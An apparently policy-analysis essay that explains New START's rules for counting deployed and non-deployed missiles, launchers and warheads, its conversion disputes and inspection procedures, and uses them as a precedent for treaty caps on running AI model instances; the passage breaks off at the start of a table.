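# New START's deployed and non-deployed counting rules as a precedent for limits on served AI models

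## The treaty, and the question it raises for AI

New START was a treaty between the United States and Russia that limited their long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026. It capped the missiles and bombers that each country kept ready for use, and the warheads counted on them, but it did not cap warheads in storage. Could an AI treaty similarly cap the models that companies and governments are running, but not the ones they only store on disk? The answer depends on what the treaty would count and what an inspector could confirm, both of which New START's negotiators had to settle for missiles.

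### The weapons

New START covered "strategic" weapons, roughly those each country can use to strike the other's homeland from its own territory or from the sea. Both countries have three kinds. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based rocket with a range above 5,500 kilometres. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) serves the same purpose from under the sea. A heavy bomber is a long-range aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs or cruise missiles.

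Each missile needs a launcher, which can be an underground silo, a large vehicle (Russia has many of these) or a tube in a submarine's hull. Crews take missiles out of their launchers for maintenance and put them back.

The warhead, the nuclear explosive itself, is a third object. On a missile it sits inside a reentry vehicle, a shell that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026), each reentry vehicle holds only one warhead, but a missile can carry several reentry vehicles. A country can also load fewer than the missile has room for, so the number of missiles in a force does not determine the number of warheads on them. A bomber can carry 16 to 20 nuclear weapons but usually carries none, because both countries keep bomber weapons in storage.

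New START classed this equipment as either "deployed" or "non-deployed". A missile was deployed when it sat in or on its launcher, with exceptions for test and training equipment. A bomber equipped for nuclear weapons was deployed unless it was a test aircraft or was at a repair or production facility. Any other missile, launcher or bomber that the treaty covered was non-deployed. Items could move back and forth between the two states. According to the State Department fact sheet *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, when a crew lifted a missile out of its silo for maintenance, both the missile and the silo became non-deployed.

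### From START to New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited warheads without requiring either side to count them directly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), each side counted the other's silos, submarine tubes and bombers, assumed that every operational launcher held a missile, and multiplied by a fixed number of warheads for that type of missile. Both sides had entered these numbers in a shared database, and in most cases the number was the largest with which the owner had tested the type. A missile listed at eight warheads counted as eight even if it carried four, unless its owner had lowered the listed figure through a restricted procedure. Under the text in the US State Department's *START Treaty*, a missile removed from its silo but kept at the same base still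 counted as being in the silo until another missile took its place.

The Moscow Treaty of 2002, by contrast, set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads for each side by the end of 2012 but did not define which warheads counted. Russia had asked for definitions and counting rules like START's but did not get them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*. The United States counted warheads on its deployed missiles along with bomber weapons stored near the aircraft at their bases, while Russia left bomber weapons out. Neither treaty limited warheads in reserve. The Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance* quotes Secretary of State Colin Powell's 2002 testimony to the Senate: "The treaty will allow you to have as many warheads as you want." The two sides had to report their totals only once, on the last day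 of 2012, and by then New START had replaced the treaty.

The two countries signed New START (formally the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*) on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. It brought back detailed definitions and inspections, and it changed how warheads were counted. Article III counts the reentry vehicles actually fitted to deployed missiles, plus one warhead for each deployed bomber. The treaty capped deployed missiles and bombers at 700, counted warheads at 1,550, and launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not, at 800. Stored warheads remained outside the limits, as they had under START. According to the Congressional Research Service's reading of their April 2009 joint statement, the two presidents had in effect decided before detailed bargaining began that the new treaty would not address non-deployed stockpiles.

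The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The parties agreed to the full five years on 3 February 2021. Russia suspended its implementation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Sobhan (2026) reported that day in *New START* that the expiry left both countries without limits on their arsenals for the first time in decades.

The first of these three treaties counted the warheads a launcher could hold, the second let each side choose what to count, and the third counted the warheads actually on each missile. The drafters of an AI treaty would face a similar choice. They could count the computing hardware able to run a model, accept each developer's own figure, or count the copies that are running.

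### Models, weights and instances

The AI models discussed here are neural networks, large webs of simple processing units. A model's weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next, and they hold everything the model has learned. Developers find these numbers by training the network. They feed it huge amounts of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes a first stage, pre-training, that takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Accelerators are specialised chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), that perform many calculations at once. A second stage, post-training, refines the model for particular uses.

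Training an AI model produces a file of weights. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI development, gives the size of the leading openly published models' weights as around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Using the finished model is called inference. An operator loads a copy of the weights into the memory of a group of accelerators, and that running copy, or instance, takes requests and produces outputs. Loading does not change the file on disk, so the operator can load it onto a second group of accelerators, and a third. By Barnett's figures, a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. If, for illustration, one instance occupies ten GPUs, the 10,000 GPUs that trained a model could hold 1,000 instances of it.

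A warhead sits on one missile at a time, and a second missile needs a second warhead, but a model's weights can be copied to many accelerators. The accelerators are the scarce item, so an inspector who counted weights files would learn almost nothing about how heavily anyone was using the models.

AI developers also use "deploying" to mean making a model available for use. To avoid confusion, "deployed" refers below only to weapons. A served model has at least one instance answering requests, while a stored model's weights are kept with no instance running. Serving includes use by the developer's own staff and software. A cap on public products alone would miss this internal use, which is the kind outsiders know least about, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

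### Why limit inference as well as training

Most proposals for restraining advanced AI target training, for practical reasons. A draft treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), restricts training runs by the number of computational operations they use, because that number is fairly easy to define and measure. Its drafters would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use computation as a stand-in.

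Legislators have also tied obligations to training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of computing), and the developer then takes on extra duties. An American executive order, since revoked, required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) compares these two instruments with the United Kingdom's non-statutory code and finds that none of them attaches an obligation to inference, though the comparison omits American state laws. The European threshold is the same whether the developer later runs ten instances of the model or ten thousand.

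This approach works well only while training computation is a good guide to what a system can do, and it is becoming a poorer one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. The clearest case is the "reasoning" system, which works through many intermediate steps before answering and so uses far more computation on each request. In 2025 these systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist. Developers also extend what a system can do, without changing its weights, by adding software known as scaffolding that lets the model use tools, keep notes and pursue a goal over many steps.

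Ansari goes further and calls the claim that training computation determines capability false at the frontier. He suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at greater length. If so, a developer could stay a factor of ten below the European threshold and make up the difference in inference. Ansari gives no measured case of this, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also records that developers have continued to train larger models. Training limits would therefore still constrain developers considerably, though less than they once did. Ansari also describes the compression of capable models until they run on consumer hardware, which weakens both kinds of limit because inspectors will not be able to count instances on private laptops.

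The amount of inference matters even when the model stays the same. A thousand instances can do roughly a thousand times the work of one, such as answering customers, searching for software flaws or doing AI research. Barnett is most concerned about AI research. A model able to automate it could speed up the discovery of better training methods through inference alone, and a cap on the size of training runs would not prevent that.

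Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), reports that monitors can currently tell training from inference by their different patterns of computation, but warns that the patterns may converge. If they do, violators of a treaty that caps training but not inference could also disguise forbidden training as permitted inference.

Barnett nonetheless considers controlling inference a poor fallback. He argues that once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, other states could probably never verify that every copy had been deleted, because the file is so small. Governments would then have to ensure that nobody was running it, which means finding and monitoring even small clusters. He thinks this may be prohibitively difficult and would much rather prevent the training. His preferred plan would leave inference on existing models unrestricted, since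 he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous.

Barnett's argument is strong against a ban on running a particular model, because a few hidden accelerators are enough to defeat the ban. It is weaker against a cap on total inference. If each side were allowed 10,000 instances, hiding 20 more would gain a rival very little, and hiding another 10,000 would require a great many chips, along with the power and space to run them. Barnett also notes that dangerous amounts of inference may be feasible only on large clusters, which would already be monitored. New START's limits were likewise caps on totals. They allowed each side hundreds of missiles and more than a thousand warheads, so a single undeclared missile would have broken the treaty without much altering the balance.

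## How the three limits worked together

Each of New START's three central limits counted a different set of objects, as set out in Articles II and III of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

| Limit | What counted toward it | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | Each deployed missile and each deployed bomber | Spare missiles, empty launchers, non-deployed bombers |
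| 1,550 | Each reentry vehicle on a deployed missile, plus one warhead per deployed bomber | Warheads in storage or on non-deployed missiles |
| 800 | Each launcher, loaded or empty, and each nuclear-equipped bomber, deployed or not | Missiles |

The 700 limit covered deployed missiles and the 800 limit covered the launchers that fire them, so a silo with a missile inside counted once toward each. A deployed bomber also counted once toward each, because it acts as its own launcher. An empty silo counted only toward the 800 limit, and a spare missile in a warehouse counted toward none of the three limits.

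The two countries had until 5 February 2018, seven years after the treaty entered into force, to meet all three limits. Each could choose its own mix of silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers. According to the Congressional Research Service, START had allowed 6,000 warheads in total but no more than 1,540 on heavy ICBMs and 1,100 on mobile ones, partly because the United States considered some of the Soviet weapons destabilising. New START dropped these sublimits, partly because the United States wanted more freedom to structure its own forces.

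### When an item counted as deployed

The definitions are in the treaty's Protocol, a technical document that forms part of the treaty. A land-based launcher was deployed if it contained an ICBM, unless it was a test launcher, a training launcher or a launcher at a space launch site. A submarine tube was deployed if it contained an SLBM and the submarine had entered the water, with an exception for testing and training. A missile had the same status as its launcher, so a missile in a test silo was non-deployed, although the silo still counted toward the 800 limit.

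New START counted a launcher as deployed if it contained any ICBM, so an inspector could check whether a launcher held a missile and work out the status of both. *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?*, a 2010 critique by Christopher Ford published by New Paradigms Forum, called the treaty's definitions "a bit circular". A non-deployed launcher was one that did not contain a deployed ICBM, and a deployed ICBM was one in a deployed launcher. The definition of a deployed launcher avoids this circularity because it doesn't depend on whether the missile is deployed.

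Bombers are not loaded into launchers, so their status depended on their equipment and location. A nuclear-equipped bomber at its air base counted as deployed even with no weapons on board. The treaty allowed each side only ten test bombers. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, the treaty set this cap because inspectors had no right to examine those bombers.

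The drafters also had to define a missile, because crews store and move some types in pieces. For those types, including every American one, the first stage (the large bottom section) counted as the whole missile. Other missiles travel in canisters that double as launch tubes. Each canister counted as holding a missile from the day it left the plant that loaded it until the missile was fired or removed for elimination. Neither rule required an inspector to see a complete missile.

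The treaty also set when each kind of item entered the count. A missile or mobile launcher entered when it first left the factory, a silo when builders first installed and closed its door, submarine tubes when the submarine was launched, and a bomber when its airframe left the assembly building. Each of these events happened in the open or left something in the open afterwards, so satellites had a chance of detecting it. "Soft-site" launchers, which are fixed land-based launchers other than silos, never counted toward the 800 limit.

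### What happened when a missile left its launcher

When a crew lifts an ICBM out of its silo for any reason, the missile and the silo both become non-deployed. The owner then has five days to notify the other country through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which each government runs for such messages. The entries for the missile and the silo change in the two countries' shared database. When the crew puts a missile back, both items become deployed again and the owner sends another notice. The database lists each missile by a unique identifier, usually its serial number, so the notices show which missiles moved as well as how many.

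These notices were a large part of the treaty's routine work. The Arms Control Association (2018) reports that by February 2018 the two countries had exchanged more than 14,700 notices about the location, movement and disposition of their weapons, or nearly six a day over seven years.

A hypothetical submarine overhaul shows how a change of status affected the three totals. The submarine has 20 loaded tubes, and each missile carries four warheads. Its owner starts from the totals the United States declared in February 2018, as the Arms Control Association gives them. The crew unloads all 20 missiles before the overhaul begins.

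| Limit | Before | Change | During overhaul |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 deployed missiles and bombers | 652 | −20 | 632 |
| 1,550 counted warheads | 1,350 | −80 | 1,270 |
| 800 launchers and bombers | 800 | 0 | 800 |

The 20 missiles go into storage and stop counting. Their 80 warheads also stop counting, even if they stay attached. The 20 empty tubes still count toward the 800 limit because the submarine can carry missiles again after the overhaul.

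The submarine's owner now has room for 20 more deployed missiles and 80 more warheads. It already has 800 launchers and cannot build more, so it can use that room only if it has other empty launchers to load. If it does load others, it may have to unload some before the submarine returns to service. According to *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, the United States expected to have up to two submarines in long overhauls at any time throughout the treaty's life. The gap of 100 between the 700 and 800 limits let a country keep launchers under repair, or for tests and training, without giving up deployed missiles.

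### START's presumption that launchers were full

Under START, the same overhaul would have left the count of deployed missiles unchanged, because that treaty presumed that every deployed launcher held a missile. The treaty's definitions, in the U.S. State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, classed every silo as a deployed launcher unless it was for testing, training or space launches. They also classed nearly every tube on a submarine that had entered the water as a deployed launcher. A missile was deployed if a deployed launcher contained it or was "considered to contain" it. New START instead made a launcher's status depend on whether it held a missile.

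The State Department's fact sheet on the new rules listed some odd results of START's presumption. The United States had retired its Peacekeeper ICBM in 2005, but the empty silos still counted as deployed launchers. So did silos and tubes awaiting demolition, many of which could no longer launch anything.

The largest distortion came from four submarines that the US Navy had rebuilt to carry cruise missiles. Their 96 former ballistic-missile tubes could no longer hold those missiles, but all 96 still counted under START as deployed SLBM launchers. The Congressional Research Service reports that each submarine counted as if it carried 24 Trident missiles with eight warheads apiece. Together, the four submarines added 768 nonexistent warheads to the US count, about an eighth of START's limit of 6,000.

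Another anomaly was that START could count stored missiles as deployed, because it set the number of deployed SLBMs by the number of tubes on submarines. If a navy had emptied 24 tubes, 24 of the missiles in its bunkers still counted as deployed, while identical missiles beside them did not.

The presumption nonetheless suited START's negotiators, who bargained during the 1980s, when neither side trusted the other's account of its forces. Satellite images can show how many silos a country has, but not whether a closed silo holds a missile. If every silo counts as full, a country gains nothing by falsely claiming that some are empty. New START counted each force more accurately, but only if the notices were honest and inspectors could check them.

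An AI treaty could likewise presume that every accelerator in a large data centre was running a restricted model. Inspectors would not have to establish what each chip was doing, but the count would include chips that were idle or running weather forecasts, and operators would object just as the owners of empty silos did.

### Why the negotiators added the 800 limit

In their Joint Understanding of July 2009, Presidents Obama and Medvedev called for two limits, one on delivery vehicles, to be set between 500 and 1,100, and one on their warheads, to be set between 1,500 and 1,675. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* records that the negotiators agreed on the third limit, of 800, during the talks to restrain breakout.

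Breakout was a risk because the other two limits covered only deployed items. Under those alone, a country could legally have kept 700 loaded launchers and built several hundred empty ones, with a spare missile in storage for each. It could have started loading them on the day it left the treaty. Under the 800 limit, it could still own any number of spare missiles but would soon run out of launchers to put them in.

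In February 2018, the United States had 652 deployed missiles and bombers out of a total of 800 launchers and bombers, so 148 were non-deployed. Russia had 527 out of 779, which left 252. Neither country could have brought all of these into use quickly, since they included launchers for tests and training and others under repair. Russia had more room to expand because it had deployed less, and 173 of its 252 would have fitted under the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The 800 limit therefore capped the size of the force a country could reach without building or restoring launchers, rather than the number of weapons it could add. For both countries, that size was close to 800.

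The limit on deployed and non-deployed launchers worked because a missile needs a launcher. Similarly, a stored AI model needs accelerators to run. A cap on running instances alone would leave a developer with stored weights and idle accelerators able to start new instances whenever it chose.

Some critics thought the negotiators should also have capped spare missiles, as START had for mobile ICBMs. START allowed each side no more than 250 non-deployed mobile ICBMs and 110 non-deployed launchers for them. The New Paradigms Forum critique pointed out that New START seemed to allow unlimited "reloads", spare missiles that a crew could load after firing the first. The 800 limit does not restrict reloads, because it counts each launcher once, however many missiles it fires.

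The Congressional Research Service argues that Russia could no longer credibly reload its launchers in wartime. Russian crews would have had to take spare missiles and loading equipment into the field and use them while American weapons were landing around them, which they had never practised. It also says that Russia was building fewer than ten missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s, and would struggle to deploy even the 700 missiles and bombers the treaty allowed. Only this second argument depends on Russia's output at the time, and no limit in the treaty would have stopped Russia from building more spares if its factories had recovered.

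The same critics asked whether a missile on a railway car would count. The Protocol defined a mobile launcher as a launching mechanism and the "self-propelled device" that carries it, and a railway car might not qualify because a locomotive pulls it. The question was hypothetical, since Russia had closed its last rail-missile base in 2007. Others replied that a railway car would fall under the broader definition of an ICBM launcher, a device intended or used to contain, prepare and launch an ICBM. The Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint committee, could also have adjusted the definition. The broader reading seems better, but the argument shows how easily a cap on launchers can lead to disputes over what counts as a launcher.

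### Where non-deployed items could be kept

The treaty did not limit the number of spare missiles, but it did limit where a country could keep them. Article IV allowed them only at submarine bases, test ranges, space launch sites, production plants, and facilities for loading, maintenance, repair, storage, and conversion or elimination. Each move between these places could take no more than 30 days. The country had to list the facilities in the database and report each move.

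According to the Congressional Research Service, a single spare missile would have been a violation if it was at an unlisted facility or somewhere other than the location recorded in the database. The other side could therefore catch a breach by finding one missile in the wrong place, without knowing how many spares existed. This helped to make up for the lack of a cap on spares, because a country that wanted a secret reserve had to hide every missile in it. A file of model weights would be easier to hide, because it is much smaller than a missile and easier to move unnoticed.

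Article IV also restricted items that might blur the line between deployed and non-deployed. Test launchers had to stay at test ranges. Each silo base could have at most one training silo for each type of missile based there. Non-deployed bombers other than test aircraft could be located only at repair or production facilities, and they counted as non-deployed because they were there. Neither side could base any of these weapons outside its own territory.

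Deployed mobile launchers, by contrast, could leave their bases and travel freely. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that a moving missile is hard to destroy, which gives its owner less reason to fire early in a crisis. The drafters therefore gave up some knowledge of where these launchers were for the sake of stability. To help track new missiles, the treaty required the United States and Russia to give each other 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory, so that the other side could point satellites at the exit.

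### How an item left the count

Emptying a launcher made it non-deployed, but it still counted toward the 800. To remove it from the count, the owner had to eliminate it, meaning destroy it, or convert it so that it could no longer do its old job. The Protocol set out the methods, and the Congressional Research Service compares them with START's:

| Item | Under START | Under New START |
|---|---|---|
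| Silo | Excavate to eight metres or blow up to six | Either of these, or fill with rubble, earth or gravel |
| Submarine tube | Cut the whole missile section, or all its tubes and the hull around them, out of the submarine | Remove the hatches, the covering structure over them and any gas generators |
| Bomber, if eliminated | Cut off the tail and wings and cut the fuselage in two | Cut off a wing or tail section, or cut the fuselage in two |

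The new methods were cheaper. The United States planned to fill 100 empty silos with gravel, 50 that had held Peacekeeper missiles and 50 that had held Minuteman III ICBMs until 2008. It could also reduce the number of tubes on a submarine that stayed in service, which START had made impossible. The US Navy planned to go from 24 working tubes to 20 on each ballistic-missile submarine.

A country could also convert a bomber to carry only conventional weapons by altering its weapons bays and outer attachment points or the launching equipment fitted to them. Satellites or inspectors on the ground had to be able to tell converted bombers from nuclear ones of the same type. A whole type could leave the count once it had no nuclear-equipped aircraft left. The United States used this rule for the B-1B, which had stopped carrying nuclear weapons but had still counted under START because nobody had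 formally converted it.

The Protocol provided for checks on some conversions. A country that converted submarine tubes by removing their hatches had to hold a one-time exhibition of a converted tube beside an unconverted one. The rules were stricter for the four cruise-missile submarines. The United States had to exhibit each of them within three years, and Russian inspectors visiting their bases could later check that the United States had not converted the tubes back. They could do this up to six times in all and no more than twice for any one submarine.

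The owner could also devise its own method for silos and bombers. It might then have to demonstrate the method, but the Congressional Research Service reads the Protocol as giving the other side no right to reject it.

### The dispute over American conversions

This last rule caused a dispute when the limits took effect in February 2018. The United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers. It reached that figure partly by converting 56 Trident II submarine tubes and 41 B-52H bombers and leaving them out of the count. Russia objected that the conversion method did not let it confirm that the tubes could no longer launch SLBMs or that the bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons. It repeated the objection in October, after the United States released its next figures. "We cannot verify that," the Russian foreign ministry said of the American claim to have met the limits, according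 to the Russian state news agency TASS (2018).

If the 97 items had counted, the American total would have been 897. The United States would still have met the other two limits. An empty tube does not count as a deployed missile, so only the 41 bombers would have raised those totals, bringing the deployed count to 693 and the warhead count to 1,391. The dispute was therefore entirely about the 800 limit, and so about how large a force the United States could assemble if it left the treaty. Russia was concerned that the United States might be able to reverse the conversions.

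The United States kept the converted items out of its published totals. The American case rests on the Protocol, which let each side develop its own conversion procedure for bombers. The other side could ask to see the procedure but could not veto it. Russia had raised concerns with the United States about some of the procedures, and a demonstration followed. The treaty's wording strongly supports the American position on the choice of method.

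According to Fox News' *Russia challenges US compliance with nuclear arms treaty*, the Russian ministry also complained that the United States had failed to let Russia verify the conversions. The treaty let the two sides argue about this in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, but it provided no arbitrator to decide whether a demonstration had been good enough.

The same weakness would be worse in an AI treaty that let operators take accelerators out of the count by assigning them to other work. An operator can often give a chip a new task by loading different software, whereas a navy needs a shipyard to put the hatches back on a missile tube. Negotiators would need to agree beforehand on what counts as proof of conversion and who decides when the two sides disagree.

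Despite the dispute over conversions, Russia confirmed its commitment to New START in its February 2018 statement and, as TASS reported, pressed the United States to keep looking for a solution both sides could accept. The two countries extended the treaty three years later.

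## Counting the warheads on missiles and checking the count

New START's limits of 700 and 800 applied to missiles, launchers and bombers. Satellites can find most of the launchers and bombers. The limit of 1,550 applied mainly to reentry vehicles, which satellites cannot count because the vehicles sit under the nose cone of a missile that is usually inside a closed silo or submarine tube. START had avoided this problem by assigning each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. New START's negotiators decided to count what each missile actually carried, and many of the treaty's inspection rules follow from that decision.

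### From a number for each type to a number for each missile

START's attribution rule made inspections simple, since inspectors only had to confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than the number listed for its type, according to *Verification of New START* (2010), a fact sheet by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group that favoured the treaty. But the rule produced totals that were far too high. In the last START data exchange, in July 2009, the United States reported more than 5,900 deployed warheads, while the Pentagon's own figure was below the Moscow Treaty's ceiling of 2,200.

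Under New START, each country declared how many warheads each of its missiles carried. Suppose a country has ten missiles of a type that START listed at eight warheads, and that six of them carry four warheads and the other four carry two. START would have counted 80 warheads, while New START would have counted 32.

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describes a "warhead" as a unit of account rather than a physical item, so the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads was not a count of nuclear explosives. The treaty called the objects themselves "reentry vehicles" on missiles and "nuclear armaments" on bombers.

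Under New START, a reentry vehicle with a conventional explosive inside counted the same as a nuclear one. The treaty's preamble mentions the effect of conventionally armed long-range missiles on strategic stability, and counting them discouraged either side from building many. The rule also made inspections easier, because inspectors only had to count reentry vehicles. If conventional ones had been exempt, either side could have declared some of its warheads conventional, and inspectors would have needed a way to tell the difference without learning how the weapons were built.

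Besides reentry vehicles, a missile's front section, which holds its payload, can carry inert ballast and decoys. Decoys help warheads get past missile defences. The treaty did not count the decoys and ballast if the missile carried at least one nuclear-armed reentry vehicle, but the owner had to show inspectors that they were not nuclear. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, this exemption was based on the assumption that neither side would gain by mixing nuclear and conventional reentry vehicles on the same missile.

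### What each side told the other

Verification began with each side's own figures, which the other side did not accept as correct merely by receiving them. Within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force, the two countries exchanged data on their missiles, launchers, bombers and warheads, broken down by base. The data included the dimensions of each type of missile, so that inspectors could measure a missile and confirm its type. The two sides had already exchanged maps of the sites that inspectors could visit.

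Each side updated the whole database, including its warhead totals, every six months. The five-day notices sent between updates did not cover changes in warheads, so a country could add or remove reentry vehicles for months without notifying anyone, even though the 1,550-warhead limit applied every day.

Missiles were easier to follow because each had a unique identifier. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* let the owner apply the identifier with its own technology but not change it afterwards. The owner put the identifier on the missile's first stage and repeated it on the canister or container. For a deployed missile, the owner also repeated it on or near the launcher, so an inspector could read it without having the missile lifted out.

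Identifiers help inspectors catch substitutions. If an inspector at a storage depot reads an identifier that the database lists at a submarine base, the owner has either failed to report a move or used the same identifier twice. A missile whose identifier is not in the database would be undeclared. Warheads had no identifiers, so inspectors could not track one from a missile to a bunker and back.

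Satellites provided a check that did not depend on the owner's cooperation. Each side agreed not to interfere with the other's satellites or use concealment that would impede them, with exceptions for normal cover at ICBM bases and for shelters that protect weapons from the weather. Shipyards were closed to inspectors because the two sides could not protect sensitive equipment there during a visit. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* says that both sides accepted this partly because satellites can generally monitor submarines.

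Declarations, identifiers, notices and satellites gave each side a good picture of the other's missiles and launchers, but for reentry vehicles they gave only a declared number. Inspectors had to look under a missile's nose cone to check that number.

### Two types of inspection

START had nine types of inspection, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. New START had two, as well as exhibitions, where one side showed the other a new or converted weapon.

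| | Type One | Type Two |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly quota for each side | 10 | 8 |
| Where | Bases for ICBMs, missile submarines and nuclear bombers | Loading, storage and repair facilities, test ranges, training facilities, closed sites, and places where weapons had been converted or eliminated |
| What inspectors could confirm | The number of deployed and non-deployed items at the base, and the number of reentry vehicles or bomber weapons on the items they chose | The number and type of non-deployed items, the results of conversion or elimination, and that closed sites had stayed closed |
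| Repeat visits | Up to two bases could receive a second visit in a year | Up to two visits a year to any one facility |

Each side could have only one inspection under way in the other's territory at a time. Only Type One inspections tested the warhead count. Type Two inspections supported the limit of 800 and the rules on where spare missiles could be. For example, a country destroying solid-fuelled missiles had to gather some of them twice a year so inspectors could see at least half of the year's total.

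### How a Type One inspection worked

The inspecting country gave at least 32 hours' notice before its team landed at one of the host's two points of entry. It did not have to name the base the team would visit in that notice. A team had at most ten inspectors, at least two of whom had to speak the host's language.

Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the base in writing. The host then had one hour to put restrictions in place there. Once they were in place, it could not remove missiles, mobile launchers or any closed vehicle large enough to hold one. It could not open silo doors or submarine hatches, or start work on installing or removing reentry vehicles. Submarines in port had to stay there. The host had to bring the team to the base within 24 hours after the team leader named it.

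Inspectors could reject a base if too many of its missiles or bombers were away. The host country had to tell the team leader how many of the base's deployed missiles or bombers were present. If fewer than 50 percent of them were present at an ICBM base, 30 percent at a submarine base, or 70 percent at an air base, the leader could pick another site served by the same point of entry, or the team could go home without using up any of its inspection quota.

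At the base, the host had up to an hour for a safety briefing and other preliminaries. It also gave the team leader a written list of the total number of warheads on the base's deployed missiles and the number of reentry vehicles on each missile. The leader then chose a missile to inspect. The host therefore had to commit to a number for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would open, and the freeze prevented it from altering the missiles to match the list.

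The order of these steps would matter just as much in an inspection of AI models. The hour between naming a missile base and freezing it was a small risk, because crews cannot change many missiles' loads in an hour. A data-centre operator could replace one model with another much faster, so inspectors would need a record of what had been running before they arrived, or a freeze that took effect almost at once.

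Under the inspection annex, inspectors at a silo could use a satellite-navigation receiver to confirm that the host had brought them to the right one. They then stood within 50 metres, where they could see the silo's upper edge, and watched the door open. They could watch the silo continuously until the host had removed the front section or prepared it for viewing. The host had to satisfy them that no vehicle or container entering or leaving the area held a reentry vehicle. These rules prevented a crew from removing warheads after a missile was chosen but before its warheads were counted.

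The host chose whether to show the front section in the launcher, beside it, in a vehicle, or at a separate site. If a crew detached the front section inside the silo, each inspector had three minutes to look at the top of the missile and confirm that the whole section had come off. Inspectors could follow the vehicle carrying the front section to the viewing site and search the room there for other reentry vehicles before the host removed the shroud, the front section's outer covering. They could also watch or seal every exit while technicians prepared the front section out of their sight.

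While preparing the front section for viewing, the host could cover the reentry vehicles to hide their design, as long as their number remained clear. Some covers were rigid, with a separate cone for each reentry vehicle, and inspectors could measure these before the host fitted them. They could look at soft covers but not measure them. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to view the covered front section from no more than five metres away and compare the number of reentry vehicles with the written list. Afterwards the team could search the room or vehicle again, including the space under the shroud, in case the host had removed a reentry vehicle during the preparation.

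Inspectors could not use cameras. If something remained unclear, they could ask the host to photograph the object, and both sides kept a copy with the inspection report.

The team could take as long as necessary to check the reentry vehicles. It then had up to 24 hours to inspect the rest of the base, unless some of its members had already done so. They could read the identifiers on all non-deployed missiles and look inside one launcher that the host had declared empty. If it held a missile, they could count that missile's reentry vehicles too.

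### The neutron test

A front section might hold six covered objects when the host had declared four reentry vehicles. If the host said the other two were decoys or ballast, it had to satisfy the inspectors that they were not nuclear. It could use a neutron detector for this, because the plutonium in a nuclear weapon gives off neutrons.

Natural background radiation also produces neutrons, so the host began by measuring the background at least 50 metres from the missile. It took two readings, and the inspectors recorded the average, B. If B was above 450 counts, the host normally had to find another spot, since a high background could hide a weak source. The inspectors then calculated a comparison number:

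comparison number = B + 4√B, rounded up

With a background of 100 counts, the comparison number is 140. With a background of 400, it is 480.

The inspectors chose the point on the object to measure, and the host placed the detector between seven centimetres and two metres from it. The host took two more readings. If their average was no higher than the comparison number, the inspectors recorded the object as non-nuclear; otherwise, they recorded that the average was higher.

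The formula allows for random variation in neutron counts. When the object emits no neutrons, the difference between two average counts has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical variation) of about √B. The margin is four standard deviations, so if the background is the same in both places, only about one harmless object in 30,000 would fail.

The host could measure the object in place or move it at least 50 metres away. If the object stayed on the missile, the host could shield the detector from neutrons from neighbouring warheads, provided the shield did not block the object itself.

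The inspectors also needed a detector that worked, and the host needed to know that it did not collect anything else. Unless the two sides agreed otherwise, the inspecting country supplied the equipment. The host could partly dismantle it for examination, and it then stayed at the point of entry in tamper-proof containers. Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* describes how Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, replaced detectors it had designed in the late 1980s for an earlier missile treaty. Russian specialists examined the new model for 30 days before approving it.

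The neutron test put the burden of proof on the owner. A limit on served AI models could do the same by counting every large computation in a data centre unless the operator could show that it was not running a served model. But neutron counting reveals almost nothing about a bomb's design, and an AI treaty would need a test that identified a computation while revealing equally little about a company's models or its customers' data.

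### What ten missiles a year could reveal

A Type One inspection at a missile or submarine base let the team choose one deployed missile for a warhead count. At an air base, the team chose up to three bombers. Each side had ten Type One inspections a year, so it could choose at most ten missiles for a warhead count, and fewer if it used any of those inspections on bombers.

Suppose that a share p of a country's missiles carry more reentry vehicles than it has declared, and that inspectors choose n missiles at random. Each chosen missile has a probability of 1 − p of being correctly declared. The chance that all n are correctly declared is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one false declaration is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 10 percent and n is 10, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

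| Share of missiles falsely declared | One year (10 missiles) | Two years (20) | Five years (50) |
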